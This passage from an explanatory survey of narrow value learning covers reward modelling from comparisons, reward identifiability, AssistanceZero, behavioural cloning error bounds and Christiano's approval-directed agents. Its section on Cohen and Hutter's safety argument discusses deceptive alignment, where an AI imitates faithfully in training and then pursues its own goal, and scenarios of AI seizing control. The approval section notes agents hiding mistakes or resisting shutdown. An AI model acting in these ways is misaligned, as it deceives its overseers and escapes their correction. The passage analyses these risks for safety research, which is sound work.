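P(A preferred to B) = exp(βG(A)) / (exp(βG(A)) + exp(βG(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

G is the discounted total reward of a course of action, and β measures how consistent the user is. This is the logistic, or Bradley-Terry, model. With two options and β set to 1, it has the same form as the maximum-entropy formula, but the engineer now chooses which options the user considers.

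The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the user's actual answer, added up over all the comparisons:

Loss = −Σ log P(chosen option preferred to rejected option)

The reward function scores the Tuesday slot, which disturbs one person, at 0.5 and the Wednesday slot, which disturbs nobody, at 0. With β at 1, the model gives a 62 percent probability that the user will prefer Tuesday. If the user does, the loss is 0.47. If they choose Wednesday, the loss is 0.97, and training reduces the gap between the two scores. If the user chose Tuesday in 62 of a hundred such comparisons, the best-fitting gap would be about half a point. Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly fit the reward model with this same loss.

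Inconsistent answers help the engineer estimate how strongly the user prefers one option. If the user chose Tuesday every time, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so the engineer would learn that the user prefers Tuesday but not by how much. When the user sometimes chooses differently, the frequency of each choice shows how close the options are, provided the choices follow the logistic formula. If the inconsistency comes from tiredness or from the order in which the options appeared, the fitted gap will be wrong.

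### Many reward functions for the same behaviour

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked what would remain uncertain about a reward function if the engineer had unlimited data. A reward function is partially identifiable when the data narrow it down to a group of functions but no further. Whether this matters depends on how the engineer uses the result, because for some uses every function in the group may lead to the same behaviour.

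Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, is the best-known way to change a reward function without changing the best policy. It assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adjusts the reward for moving from s to s′:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential of a final state is zero. Over a whole task, the adjustments cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the system can't affect.

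For example, suppose the assistant first collects replies and then books the meeting. The original reward is 0 for collecting replies and 1 for booking, and γ is 0.9, so the discounted total is 0.9. If the state "all replies in" has a potential of 2 and every other state has a potential of 0, collecting replies now earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and booking earns 1 − 2 = −1. The discounted total is 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9, as before. An assistant that plans properly with the new reward function behaves the same way, but anyone who read that function as a statement of the user's values would think the user loved collecting replies and hated booking meetings.

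The amount of ambiguity depends on the kind of evidence. In Skalse and colleagues' results, a transition is one step from a state, through an action, to the next state.

| Unlimited evidence of this kind | What it leaves undetermined |
| --- | --- |
| Optimal behaviour in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Behaviour that favours better actions in the assumed noisy way | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible results |
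| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of action | Shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and the reward of transitions nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only the reward of impossible transitions |
| Perfectly consistent comparisons of fragments | At least the overall scale, and the reward of impossible transitions |

Most of this ambiguity is harmless for an assistant that keeps working in the environment where it learned, because all the remaining functions recommend optimal actions. The exception is when the assistant learns from perfectly consistent comparisons, which reveal only the order of the user's preferences. Suppose the user prefers a quiet Tuesday slot to a disruptive one, and a disruptive one to no meeting. The assistant can't tell from this order whether to take the disruptive slot now or wait for an even chance of getting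 the quiet one and otherwise no meeting.

Two reward functions that recommend the same actions in training can recommend different ones when an action starts to have different results. Suppose that in training half of all clients accept when the assistant offers ten o'clock. The true reward is 1 if the client accepts and 0 if they decline, while a rival function reverses these values. Both make the offer worth 0.5 on average, so both recommend it over a phone call worth 0.3, and no record of the user's behaviour can separate them. The user then takes on clients who accept 90 percent of the time. The offer is now worth 0.9 under the true function but 0.1 under the rival, so an assistant with the rival function phones clients instead of making an offer they would probably accept.

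Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the evidence doesn't determine how reward is divided among an action's possible results. Then, wherever those results change in frequency, a reward function can fit the training data perfectly and still give the action any expected reward. This is a worst case, and a learning algorithm with sensible assumptions would be unlikely to choose a function that rewards refusals. The proof also requires that the reward can depend on what happens after the action. If it depends only on the current state and action, this ambiguity disappears, but the reward function can no longer score acceptance and refusal differently when they happen.

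Potential shaping, by contrast, remains harmless when actions start to have different results, but it can do damage if the engineer changes the discount. In the booking example, once all the replies are in, each step of waiting has a shaped reward of 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. With γ at 0.9, the total for waiting forever is −2, so the assistant books at once for a reward of −1. If the engineer makes the planner more short-sighted by lowering γ to 0.5, the total for waiting forever is only −0.4, and the assistant never books the meeting. Under the original function, it would still have booked.

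Better evidence can remove some of these possibilities. Asking the user to compare an accepted offer with a refused one would settle that case. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that, for a standard kind of noisily rational behaviour, demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity. An engineer could therefore learn more from the user's London and Singapore appointments together than from any number in London alone. Data from one environment may also fail to separate means from ends, as with the contract that lapsed on Wednesday.

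### When human error matters

All these methods learn from people who make mistakes. Those mistakes matter less in a bounded domain than in ambitious value learning, partly because the standard is lower. Abbeel and Ng's method does not need an optimal demonstrator, because it guarantees only that the system will do about as well as the demonstrator did. If the user inconveniences 10 percent of attendees through carelessness, an assistant that does the same has met the standard. An ambitious learner also has to judge unfamiliar situations, which is one reason Shah gives why it must model people as suboptimal.

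Random mistakes also tend to average out. The maximum-entropy and logistic models allow for a user occasionally picking the wrong slot by accident, and more data reduces the effect. More data doesn't correct systematic mistakes, such as those of the user who never opens other people's calendars. Suppose that in forty cases this user could have offered either of two Tuesday slots, one of which would inconvenience a colleague, and they offered each kind twenty times. An even split fits a weight of zero, as if the user did not care about colleagues at all. Four thousand cases with the same split would produce the same estimate, with more confidence.

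In a domain this small, the engineer can fix the problem by computing the feature from what the user had seen when writing the email. The forty cases then contain no information about colleagues, and the weight comes from other cases, such as those where a colleague had mentioned a clash in the thread. When the assistant plans, it applies that weight to the full calendars, so it takes the colleague's hospital visit into account even though the user would have missed it. This fix requires someone to know what the user's mistake was. An engineer can probably list the common mistakes in scheduling, but not those a person makes in choosing a career.

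Error therefore becomes a serious problem again when the system has to do better than the person and nobody has identified the person's mistakes. The same happens when questions are hard enough that people waver, as in the kidney allocation study, or when users compare outcomes they cannot evaluate. Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations rarely fit any standard choice model perfectly, so their results, which assume the model is correct, describe the best case.

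### A test in Minecraft

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) compared assistants trained by imitation with one that infers its user's goal. The assistants had to help a user build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. The user could see a blueprint of the finished house, but the assistant could see only the blocks and the user's actions.

This is an example of an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but at first only the person knows what the reward depends on. Here, correctly placing or removing a block earned one point, and doing so incorrectly lost one. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The building area in this one measured 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and allowed more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, though real houses are regular enough that the outline of a wall helps predict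 much of the rest.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The resulting assistant did almost nothing, because early in training most of its guesses were wrong and lost points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers warned that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the user from acting in order to take the actions itself.

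Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the chess-playing program described earlier. A neural network predicts which kind of block belongs in each position and what the user will do next. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate possible actions and choose among them. Training improves the predictions by comparing them with the real blueprint and the user's real actions. It also teaches the network to choose the actions that the search selects.

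The search needs a model of the user, so Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, half of them with a human helper. They compared how well eight models predicted people's actions, using cross entropy, where lower is better. The two models that assumed near-optimal building scored 12.2 and 6.9 on people building alone, while the best behavioural cloning model scored 1.9. The near-optimal models also produced the worst assistants. So assuming that people choose nearly perfectly worked poorly even in a domain as narrow as building a small house. The cloned model predicted actions well but built too slowly, completing 41 percent of a house in ten minutes compared with 80 percent for real people. A combination of cloning and planning completed 75 percent and scored 2.0, so they used that.

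They then compared the finished assistant with two trained by imitation. One, which could not see the blueprint, learned from 10,000 simulated sessions to predict a builder's next action, much as a code-completion tool does. The other started from that model and learned to copy the human helper. Each assistant worked with the simulated user on houses it had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | User's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
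| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies the human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Infers the goal (AssistanceZero) | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also tested the assistants by building the same house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. They didn't know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the copying assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the user removed one or two blocks, it would remove the rest of the extra layer.

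The result is good evidence that inferring a goal can work far beyond toy problems, but weaker evidence that it beats imitation in general. The copying assistant had only nine sessions of human help to learn from, although Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings to improve it. AssistanceZero practised with a simulated user and learned from the correct blueprints. The assistant that predicted the builder had plenty of data, but it was imitating someone who could see the blueprint, and good help often means doing something other than what the user is about to do. The comparison also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Laidlaw and colleagues thought would be hard to apply because a judge would have to compare single actions, such as moving left and moving up, whose value depends on what comes later.

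The task also avoided some of the hardest parts of learning what someone wants. The blueprint was fixed and the user could see it, so the goal didn't change during the session and nobody regretted it afterwards. The designers had decided in advance what a correct block was worth and that the goal would be an arrangement of blocks, so the assistant only had to work out which arrangement the user had in mind.

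Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a similar game for coding assistants, where the goal is a set of tests the finished program should pass. If the user could not see some of the tests, the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed. Someone would still have to write tests for many training tasks, and the tests would have to capture what users want. A user who asks for a bug fix usually has no such tests, and may find out what they wanted only when the fix breaks something else.

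## Behavioural cloning: copying what the person does

Behavioural cloning does not require working out what the user wants, so nobody has to write tests, choose features or make assumptions about how the user's choices relate to their aims.

### The training loss

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse the most widely used version, which adds up one term for every step of every recorded run:

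Loss(π) = Σ log(1 / π(a | s))

Here s is a situation in the records, a is the action the demonstrator took, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to that action. Suppose the scheduling assistant's policy offers ten o'clock with probability 0.9 and checks with the user with probability 0.1. A record in which the user offered ten adds 0.11 to the loss, and one in which the user hesitated and checked adds 2.30. If users in this situation offer ten 80 percent of the time, this policy's average loss is 0.54. A policy that offers ten with probability 0.8 has the lowest possible average loss, 0.50, so training pushes the policy towards the users' frequencies. Developers train language models to predict text with the same loss, so supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers is also a form of cloning.

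Behavioural cloning learns from demonstrations alone, without a reward function, a model of how actions affect the world, or practice. The set of candidate policies must include one close to the demonstrator's, an important condition that Foster and colleagues call realizability.

### How small errors compound

Engineers usually measure a cloner's error rate on the demonstrator's own records. In use, however, the cloner's actions affect what it sees next. Suppose the assistant offers the same ten o'clock slot to two people and both accept. The user never double-booked, so the records contain no email that fixes a double booking, and the measured error rate no longer applies. The assistant's next reply is more likely to be wrong, which may make the thread even less like those in the records.

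Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result for tasks of T steps where each step costs between 0 and 1. If the cloner errs at an average rate of ε in the demonstrator's situations, then

cost of cloner ≤ cost of demonstrator + T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, T²ε is 100. That is the most that 100 steps can cost, so the bound rules out nothing. How many mistakes the cloner really makes depends on what follows a mistake:

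| What happens after a mistake | Expected mistakes in 100 steps |
| --- | --- |
| The next step is as easy as before | 1 |
| Every step is wrong until a second error cancels the first | 29 |
| Every later step is wrong | 37 |
| Every later step is wrong, and the cloner always errs on step one | 100 |

The second row uses a formula that Ross and colleagues quote from earlier work on predicting sequences. For a 10-step task, the formula gives about half a mistake, so a task ten times as long produces 55 times as many mistakes. The last row shows why nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. Suppose a cloner always gets the first step wrong but would get the other 99 right in the demonstrator's situations. Its average error rate is exactly 0.01, but it never reaches the situations where it would get those 99 steps right.

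#### Labelling the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, that collects training data where the learner actually goes:

1. The demonstrator does the task, and the engineer trains a cloner on the records.
2. The cloner does the task itself, sometimes sharing control with the demonstrator.
3. The demonstrator labels every situation the cloner reached with the action they would have taken there.
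4. The engineer adds these labels to the old data, trains a new cloner on everything, and returns to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the cloners has an expected extra cost of about uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If the demonstrator can correct any mistake at an added cost of 1, an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps adds about 1 to the expected total cost. But u can be as large as 100 when a mistake is irreversible, and the bound is then no better than the one for cloning.

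The two error rates are not quite comparable. DAgger's ε is the error on situations the learners reached, which may be harder to get down to 0.01 than the error on tidy records. Labelling also takes the demonstrator's time. The scheduling assistant's user would have to say how they would fix threads they would never have mishandled, and for a robot or a car, somebody has to let the learner make real mistakes. In the tests, DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing game, where a human provided the labels, and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*, where a planning program provided them.

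### The 2024 revision

For over a decade, researchers took the squared horizon as a reason to prefer interactive methods. Foster and colleagues showed that the square comes partly from how the older analysis counts errors. That analysis first sets a bound on the error per step. The bound falls as the engineer records more runs, but not as the runs get longer. The analysis then multiplies this bound by the length of the task to allow for drift.

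Their analysis counts whole runs instead. Until the cloner first differs from a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, both pass through the same situations. The chance that the cloner departs from the demonstrator somewhere when acting alone is therefore equal to the chance that it would depart somewhere along a run by the demonstrator. A run with a departure can lose at most R, the largest total reward available, so drift adds nothing further. Training with the logarithmic loss controls the error over whole runs, which gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

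reward of demonstrator − reward of cloner ≤ 8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n,

where n is the number of recorded runs and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. With a million candidates, a 95 percent chance of success and a total reward between 0 and 1, about 1,400 runs are enough to come within 0.1 of the demonstrator, whether a run has ten steps or a thousand. If every step can earn a point, R grows with the horizon, and so does the number of runs needed for a fixed total loss. The older analysis made that number grow with the square.

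The table still holds, because a cloner that errs on 1 step in 100 can lose everything. But under the new result, an engineer with long recordings can expect a much lower error rate per step than the older analysis allowed. If the cloner departs from the demonstrator on only 1 run in 100, it loses on average at most 1 point out of 100.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, under the same conditions, no interactive method can beat this result in general, though interaction can still help in particular tasks. In their two-step example, the demonstrator's first move is very hard to copy, but a wrong first move is easy to correct. DAgger can learn the correction instead of the hard move that a cloner has to learn.

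These conditions are hard to meet when the demonstrator is human. The policy has to use the same parameters at every step, as modern neural networks usually do. The demonstrator also has to be consistent, which people are not. If the demonstrator varies and every step of the task earns reward, the number of runs needed can still grow with the square of the horizon, even with interaction. Finally, the candidate policies have to include the demonstrator's. Foster and colleagues guaranteed this in their experiments by training one neural network to imitate another of the same design. The loss did not grow noticeably with the length of the task for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. It did grow when the task was to close a sequence of brackets correctly, because longer sequences required a more complicated expert.

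Later work suggests that this last condition is the one that usually fails. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested cloning in tasks where the learner cannot observe everything relevant, and found that cloning's losses depended strongly on the horizon, while DAgger's depended on it less. The paper compares this with Foster and colleagues' results and suggests that the main cause may be a mismatch between the demonstrator and the candidate policies, more than a shortage of data. A scheduling assistant has this problem if its user settles half the arrangements by phone, because reading more emails won't enable it to copy decisions that depend on calls it didn't hear.

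### When actions are continuous

The whole-run argument relies on the cloner sometimes doing exactly what the demonstrator did. The cloner can match a word or a chess move exactly, but its steering angle will practically always be off by some fraction of a degree. Every run therefore contains a departure, and the bound becomes useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that the difficulty is real and not only a gap in the proof. They studied systems that look easy to control because the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, both when nobody is steering and when the demonstrator is. Yet for some of these systems, any learner that produces a smooth, deterministic policy from demonstrations alone makes larger errors in use than on the demonstrations, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length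 of the task. If that factor grew by 10% per step, an error could become nearly 14,000 times larger over 100 steps.

In the proof, the learner faces two candidate systems and has too little data to tell them apart. Each demonstrator's policy keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. The learner could avoid instability by doing nothing, since both systems settle down by themselves, but then it would not be imitating the demonstrator. Any smooth policy that copies the demonstrations well enough destabilises one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing and acting at random both ended up with smaller errors than every learned policy.

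The result also applies to inverse reinforcement learning if the learner can't practise in the environment. If the system may be unstable when left alone, the result applies to every method that uses only the demonstrator's ordinary runs. But plain cloning does work when the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed two remedies that robotics engineers already used:

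- **Action chunking.** The policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without looking again. If the system settles down by itself, this prevents exponential growth, because the policy has fewer chances to react to its own errors.
- **Noise injection.** The engineer adds small random disturbances while the demonstrator acts, so the records show how the demonstrator recovers. This also works in systems that are unstable when left alone.

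Noise injection collects examples of recovering from errors and doesn't need DAgger's repeated rounds of labelling. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, in theory, near-optimal imitation doesn't require these rounds.

Two papers from August 2026 question the explanation for chunking, though not its usefulness. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* proves that error can grow as fast as 2^H over H steps, and that chunks of k actions reduce this to about (k + 1)^(H/k). For 20 steps and chunks of five, the factor falls from about a million to about 1,300. But a policy that acts on old observations without committing to a chunk gets exactly the same reduction. If compounding error were the main reason for long chunks, more data or injected noise should make short ones best. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* found that these changes had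 only modest effects. It mattered more whether the demonstrator's actions depended on the present situation alone or also on earlier events. With only 100 demonstrations, however, compounding error did make long chunks preferable.

Even a policy that scores well on unseen demonstrations can perform badly in use. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analysed robots in which a low-level controller moves each joint towards the position the policy outputs. The chance of failure depends on the policy's error multiplied by how much the controller amplifies it. A stiff, lightly damped controller can therefore do worse than a soft, heavily damped one, even if its policy has a lower error. The exponential results do not apply directly to an assistant that writes emails, because it chooses among discrete words.

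### The demonstrator's ceiling

All these guarantees limit how much worse the cloner performs than the demonstrator. They don't ensure that it will perform better, and the demonstrator may be bad at the task. The loss is lowest when the policy copies the demonstrator exactly, including the mistakes.

A cloner can perform slightly above this level. Suppose the user picks a good slot 90 percent of the time and a careless one 10 percent of the time. A cloner that always sends the most likely reply never picks the careless slot. But this removes only the mistakes that the user rarely makes in a given situation. If the user never opens other people's calendars, they make the same mistake every time, so the most likely reply contains it too.

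To do reliably better, a learner needs information that the demonstrations lack. Comparisons are one source, and the engineer's knowledge of which features are good or bad is another. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe apprenticeship learning as a search for a policy that beats the demonstrator on every cost function in some class:

minimise over policies π: the largest value, over costs c in the class, of (expected cost of π − expected cost of demonstrator).

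Suppose the user misses Tuesday 20 percent of the time and disturbs 10 percent of attendees, while a new policy misses Tuesday 15 percent of the time and disturbs 8 percent. If the engineer knows that both are bad, the class can contain every weighted average of the two, and the new policy beats the user by at least 0.02 whatever the weights. Abbeel and Ng's method matches features without assuming which are good. It counts the same improvement as an error of 0.054 because it allows for the possibility that the user likes disturbing people.

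This advantage depends on the class of costs covering what the user cares about. If the user also wants to finish before lunch and no cost in the class includes this, the new policy can beat the user on every cost in the class and still be worse. The learner must also be able to practise or run simulations, because no demonstration shows behaviour better than the demonstrator's.

### Where copying meets value learning

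Inferring a reward and then optimising it looks like a different activity from copying. Ho and Ermon showed that it can come to the same thing. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action there, giving less weight to later steps:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σ γᵗ P(situation at time t is s)

An engineer can infer a reward by the maximum-entropy method, with no restriction on what the reward can be, and then train a policy on it with the same preference for randomness. Ho and Ermon showed that this policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. No two policies have the same occupancy measure, so it is the demonstrator's policy.

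For example, suppose the user offers ten o'clock 70 percent of the time and eleven 30 percent of the time. The reward that best fits these choices is log 0.7 for ten and log 0.3 for eleven, or −0.36 and −1.20. A policy that picks options with probability proportional to the exponential of their reward then offers the two times at the same 70 and 30 percent rates, so the reward only records the user's frequencies in another form.

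The equivalence holds for unlimited data and unrestricted rewards. With only a few hundred records, exact matching would rule out every action the user didn't take, so practical methods restrict or penalise the reward. This builds in some assumption about what the user could want. Ho and Ermon's algorithm skips the separate reward-inference step and trains a policy to make its visits resemble the demonstrator's. Unlike in cloning, the learner practises in the environment, so training penalises it for entering situations the demonstrator never visits.

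#### A learner that can do only half the job

The equivalence also assumes that the learner can carry out any policy. In the earlier example from a commenter on *What is narrow value learning?*, a person does X half the time and Y half the time, and the learner can reproduce only X. Suppose X is offering a free slot and Y is a complicated swap of six people's meetings. The user does each equally often, so under the maximum-entropy model they are worth the same, say 1 point each. A botched swap loses 2 points.

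- The user earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.
- The cloner earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5.
- The learner that infers the reward and maximises it always does X and earns 1.

The cloner would do better to send nothing at all. More training doesn't help, because a policy that often botches the swap can have a lower loss than a safer one. Suppose the cloner can narrow the swap down to a hundred possibilities but can't tell which is right. If it gives half its probability to X and spreads the other half over the hundred, its average loss is 3.0. If it gives 99 percent to X and spreads the rest, it is safer, but its average loss is 4.6, because the loss is high when the right swap is one it considers unlikely.

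Unlike the cloner, the learner that infers the reward has to find out, by practice or simulation, that its own swaps go wrong. Its reward function also has to score a botched swap badly, even though no record contains one. Finally, the learner has to maximise the reward alone. If it keeps the preference for randomness in Ho and Ermon's result, it still attempts the swap about 5 percent of the time and earns 0.86.

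"Always X" may also be the wrong lesson. If the user alternates so that the same colleagues don't always get the inconvenient slot, the alternation itself has value, which a reward that scores each email separately misses. The example still helps distinguish imitation from value learning. A learner is imitating if it aims to match how often the demonstrator chooses each option, even if it computes a reward along the way, whereas it is learning values if it uses the reward to judge its own options and rejects those it would carry out badly.

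### Whether imitating people is safe

Copying people limits how useful a cloner can be, and may also limit how dangerous it can be. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that even a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. A system that took control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes an advanced imitator to imitate well.

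Their article answers six objections, three of which suppose that part of the imitator acquires its own goals. Yudkowsky's 2008 version is that accurate prediction requires choosing what to think about, so the predictor contains a component that pursues accuracy and might seize resources to get it. In the preprint of the article, Cohen and Hutter reply that such a component would learn from experience what its choices do. Its choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to, so the simplest adequate account of their effects includes only that computation. The component may know a great deal about the outside world without representing its choices as a way to change it.

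Yudkowsky later argued that a system able to simulate human planning contains the ability to plan, and that good planning leads to seizing control. Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator needs only the imperfect planning that people do. Working out a plan is also different from carrying it out. A predictor may compute the emails that would get a factory built, but Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason why it would send them.

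Cohen and Hutter give the most space to an objection adapted from Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 account of deceptive alignment. In this version, the component imitates faithfully during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its own goal once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper's examples concern reinforcement learning. They then argue that training would wear the component away. It only signals the rest of the network to imitate, and a constant "yes" would work as well, so training would favour using its parameters for something more useful. They grant that this argument is not conclusive, and that it becomes more complicated when different parts of a network share parameters.

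The other objections concern what the imitator infers from its data. David Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal optimally" may be a simpler explanation of some human actions than "achieve it as a human would". Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to explain all its data, which include no examples of people taking over the world to make sure of a goal. Gwern Branwen imagined a system that takes itself for the superintelligence in a story and continues the plot. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author would not know how to take over the world, so a faithful continuation would contain no plan that works. Christiano argued, claiming only that he might be correct, that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that its data come from intelligent beings elsewhere, who will slip in a harmful "mistake" at the right moment. Cohen and Hutter think a hypothesis without these beings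 explains the same data more simply.

Several of these replies depend on advanced learners preferring simple explanations, which is plausible but hard to check in a particular neural network. A more direct objection is that nobody has had total power, so nobody knows what a person would do with it, and the records can't show that an imitator would refrain. This weakens the premise about extinction less than the one about control, since even a tyrant usually wants subjects. The objection also applies only if the imitator first acquires such power, and a system that acts as people do has no obvious way to get it.

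The argument assumes good imitation, but errors can compound over a long task and make the imitation worse. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) addresses this problem for a learner that can ask the demonstrator what to do. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, the paper can put an upper limit on its probability with the learner acting instead. The learner's questions rapidly become less frequent. The result covers environments that never restart, where one mistake could otherwise change everything that follows.

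This conclusion does not extend to every system that begins as an imitator. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents trained to plan over the long term as competently as possible, and they think regulators will have to restrict the spread of such agents. Developers often combine the two approaches by training a model to predict human text, then improving it with reinforcement learning that penalises it for moving too far from the original model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this penalty is not a reliable safeguard when the original model is a Bayesian predictor, which weighs many possible explanations of its data. A developer who wants an assistant to exceed the people it learned from therefore can't rely on the penalty to preserve the safety of imitation.

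## Approval-directed agents: taking the action a person would rate highest

Christiano's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, that takes the action it expects its overseer, Hugh, would rate highest after long consideration. Unlike a cloner, an approval-directed agent can use people's ability to recognise a good action they would never have thought of taking.

If Arthur, the agent, could use a system that answers questions in ordinary language, Christiano would ask it how Hugh, the human overseer, would rate an action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. A scheduling assistant might predict ratings of 0.6 for offering ten o'clock, 0.7 for checking with the user and 0.9 for offering eleven. It would then offer eleven.

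### The lesser of two abilities

A high rating doesn't guarantee a good result. In chess, Arthur plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. Arthur doesn't play a winning sacrifice if Hugh would mistake it for a blunder, or if Arthur can't tell that Hugh would see that it wins. A decision has to look good to both of them, so the less able of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be.

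Christiano suggests several ways to raise Hugh's ability, most of which rely on the rating being hypothetical:

- Hugh can think about each decision for much longer than would be practical if he had to make it himself.
- He can rate smaller decisions. In chess, he might rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore, instead of the final move. If Arthur makes billions of small choices a second and Hugh can think in depth about each, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh.
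- He can have powerful computers, assistants or the benefit of hindsight.
- He can get help from Arthur, which might advise him on his ratings or oversee a more capable successor itself.

Since Arthur only imagines the ratings, Hugh can also oversee many agents at once while he does something else.

The more help the imagined Hugh gets, the harder he is to predict, because nobody has examples of what he would say. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano preferred to train the agent on real examples, so somebody has to actually do the reflection. He had in mind people working with existing AI systems for perhaps a week, and he left open whether this would inform them well enough to judge the agent's decisions. Very long reflection, even when imaginary, might also lead Hugh to care less about the real world or convince him that he was living in a simulation. Christiano thought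 a few hours at a desk under normal conditions would be much less likely to change Hugh's values.

Christiano concludes, however, that an overseer needs to know only what the agent knows. Suppose a diamond is in one of two boxes, and Arthur's evidence gives box A a 70 percent chance. Hugh could eventually find out which box holds the diamond, but Arthur can't predict what Hugh would find, so the discovery would not improve Arthur's choice. To guide Arthur to the better bet, Hugh only has to weigh the evidence Arthur has. An ambitious value learner must judge whole possible futures, which would take far more knowledge.

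He also expects approval-directed agents to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent will work carelessly, and he will probably notice. An agent that pursued a badly specified goal would have a reason to hide the mistake from him. If Hugh would want the agent to shut down when he tells it to, it shuts down, even if it calculates that staying on would serve him better. Both examples assume that Arthur predicts Hugh correctly. An agent with a wrong model of Hugh might keep working because it expects him to approve.

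### How Hugh should rate a risky bridge

Even a well-informed overseer can cause an accident by rating actions on the wrong scale. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold.

Suppose Hugh gives the best action a rating of 1 and every other action 0. If the bridge is sound, crossing gets 1 and the detour gets 0. If it is about to collapse, the ratings are the other way round. Arthur doesn't know which case it is in, so it averages:

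- Crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- Detour: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Arthur drives across, because all-or-nothing ratings measure only how likely an action is to be the best one. A collapse scores no lower than arriving late.

Now suppose Hugh's ratings reflect the stakes. He rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.9 because it wastes some time, and a collapse −1,000.

- Crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01
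- Detour: 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9

Arthur takes the detour. With these values, it would cross only if the chance of collapse were below about 1 in 10,000.

Christiano's other remedy is for Hugh to rate actions by what Arthur knew at the time. Hugh would then rate crossing the bridge badly even if he knew it was sound, because Arthur was taking a risk. This requires Hugh to understand what Arthur was thinking and which possibilities it had considered. Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both remedies.

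Ratings that reflect the stakes also work only if Arthur predicts them accurately. If Hugh has to fit the same values onto a scale from 0 to 1, a collapse scores 0, a detour 0.9999 and a safe crossing 1. The expected rating is then 0.99 for crossing and 0.9999 for the detour, so an error of one hundredth in Arthur's predictions could lead it to cross the bridge. Partly for this reason, the overseer should not rely on predictions alone. Christiano suggests that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants, so that Arthur also asks when it only thinks it knows.

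### Predicting approval and causing it

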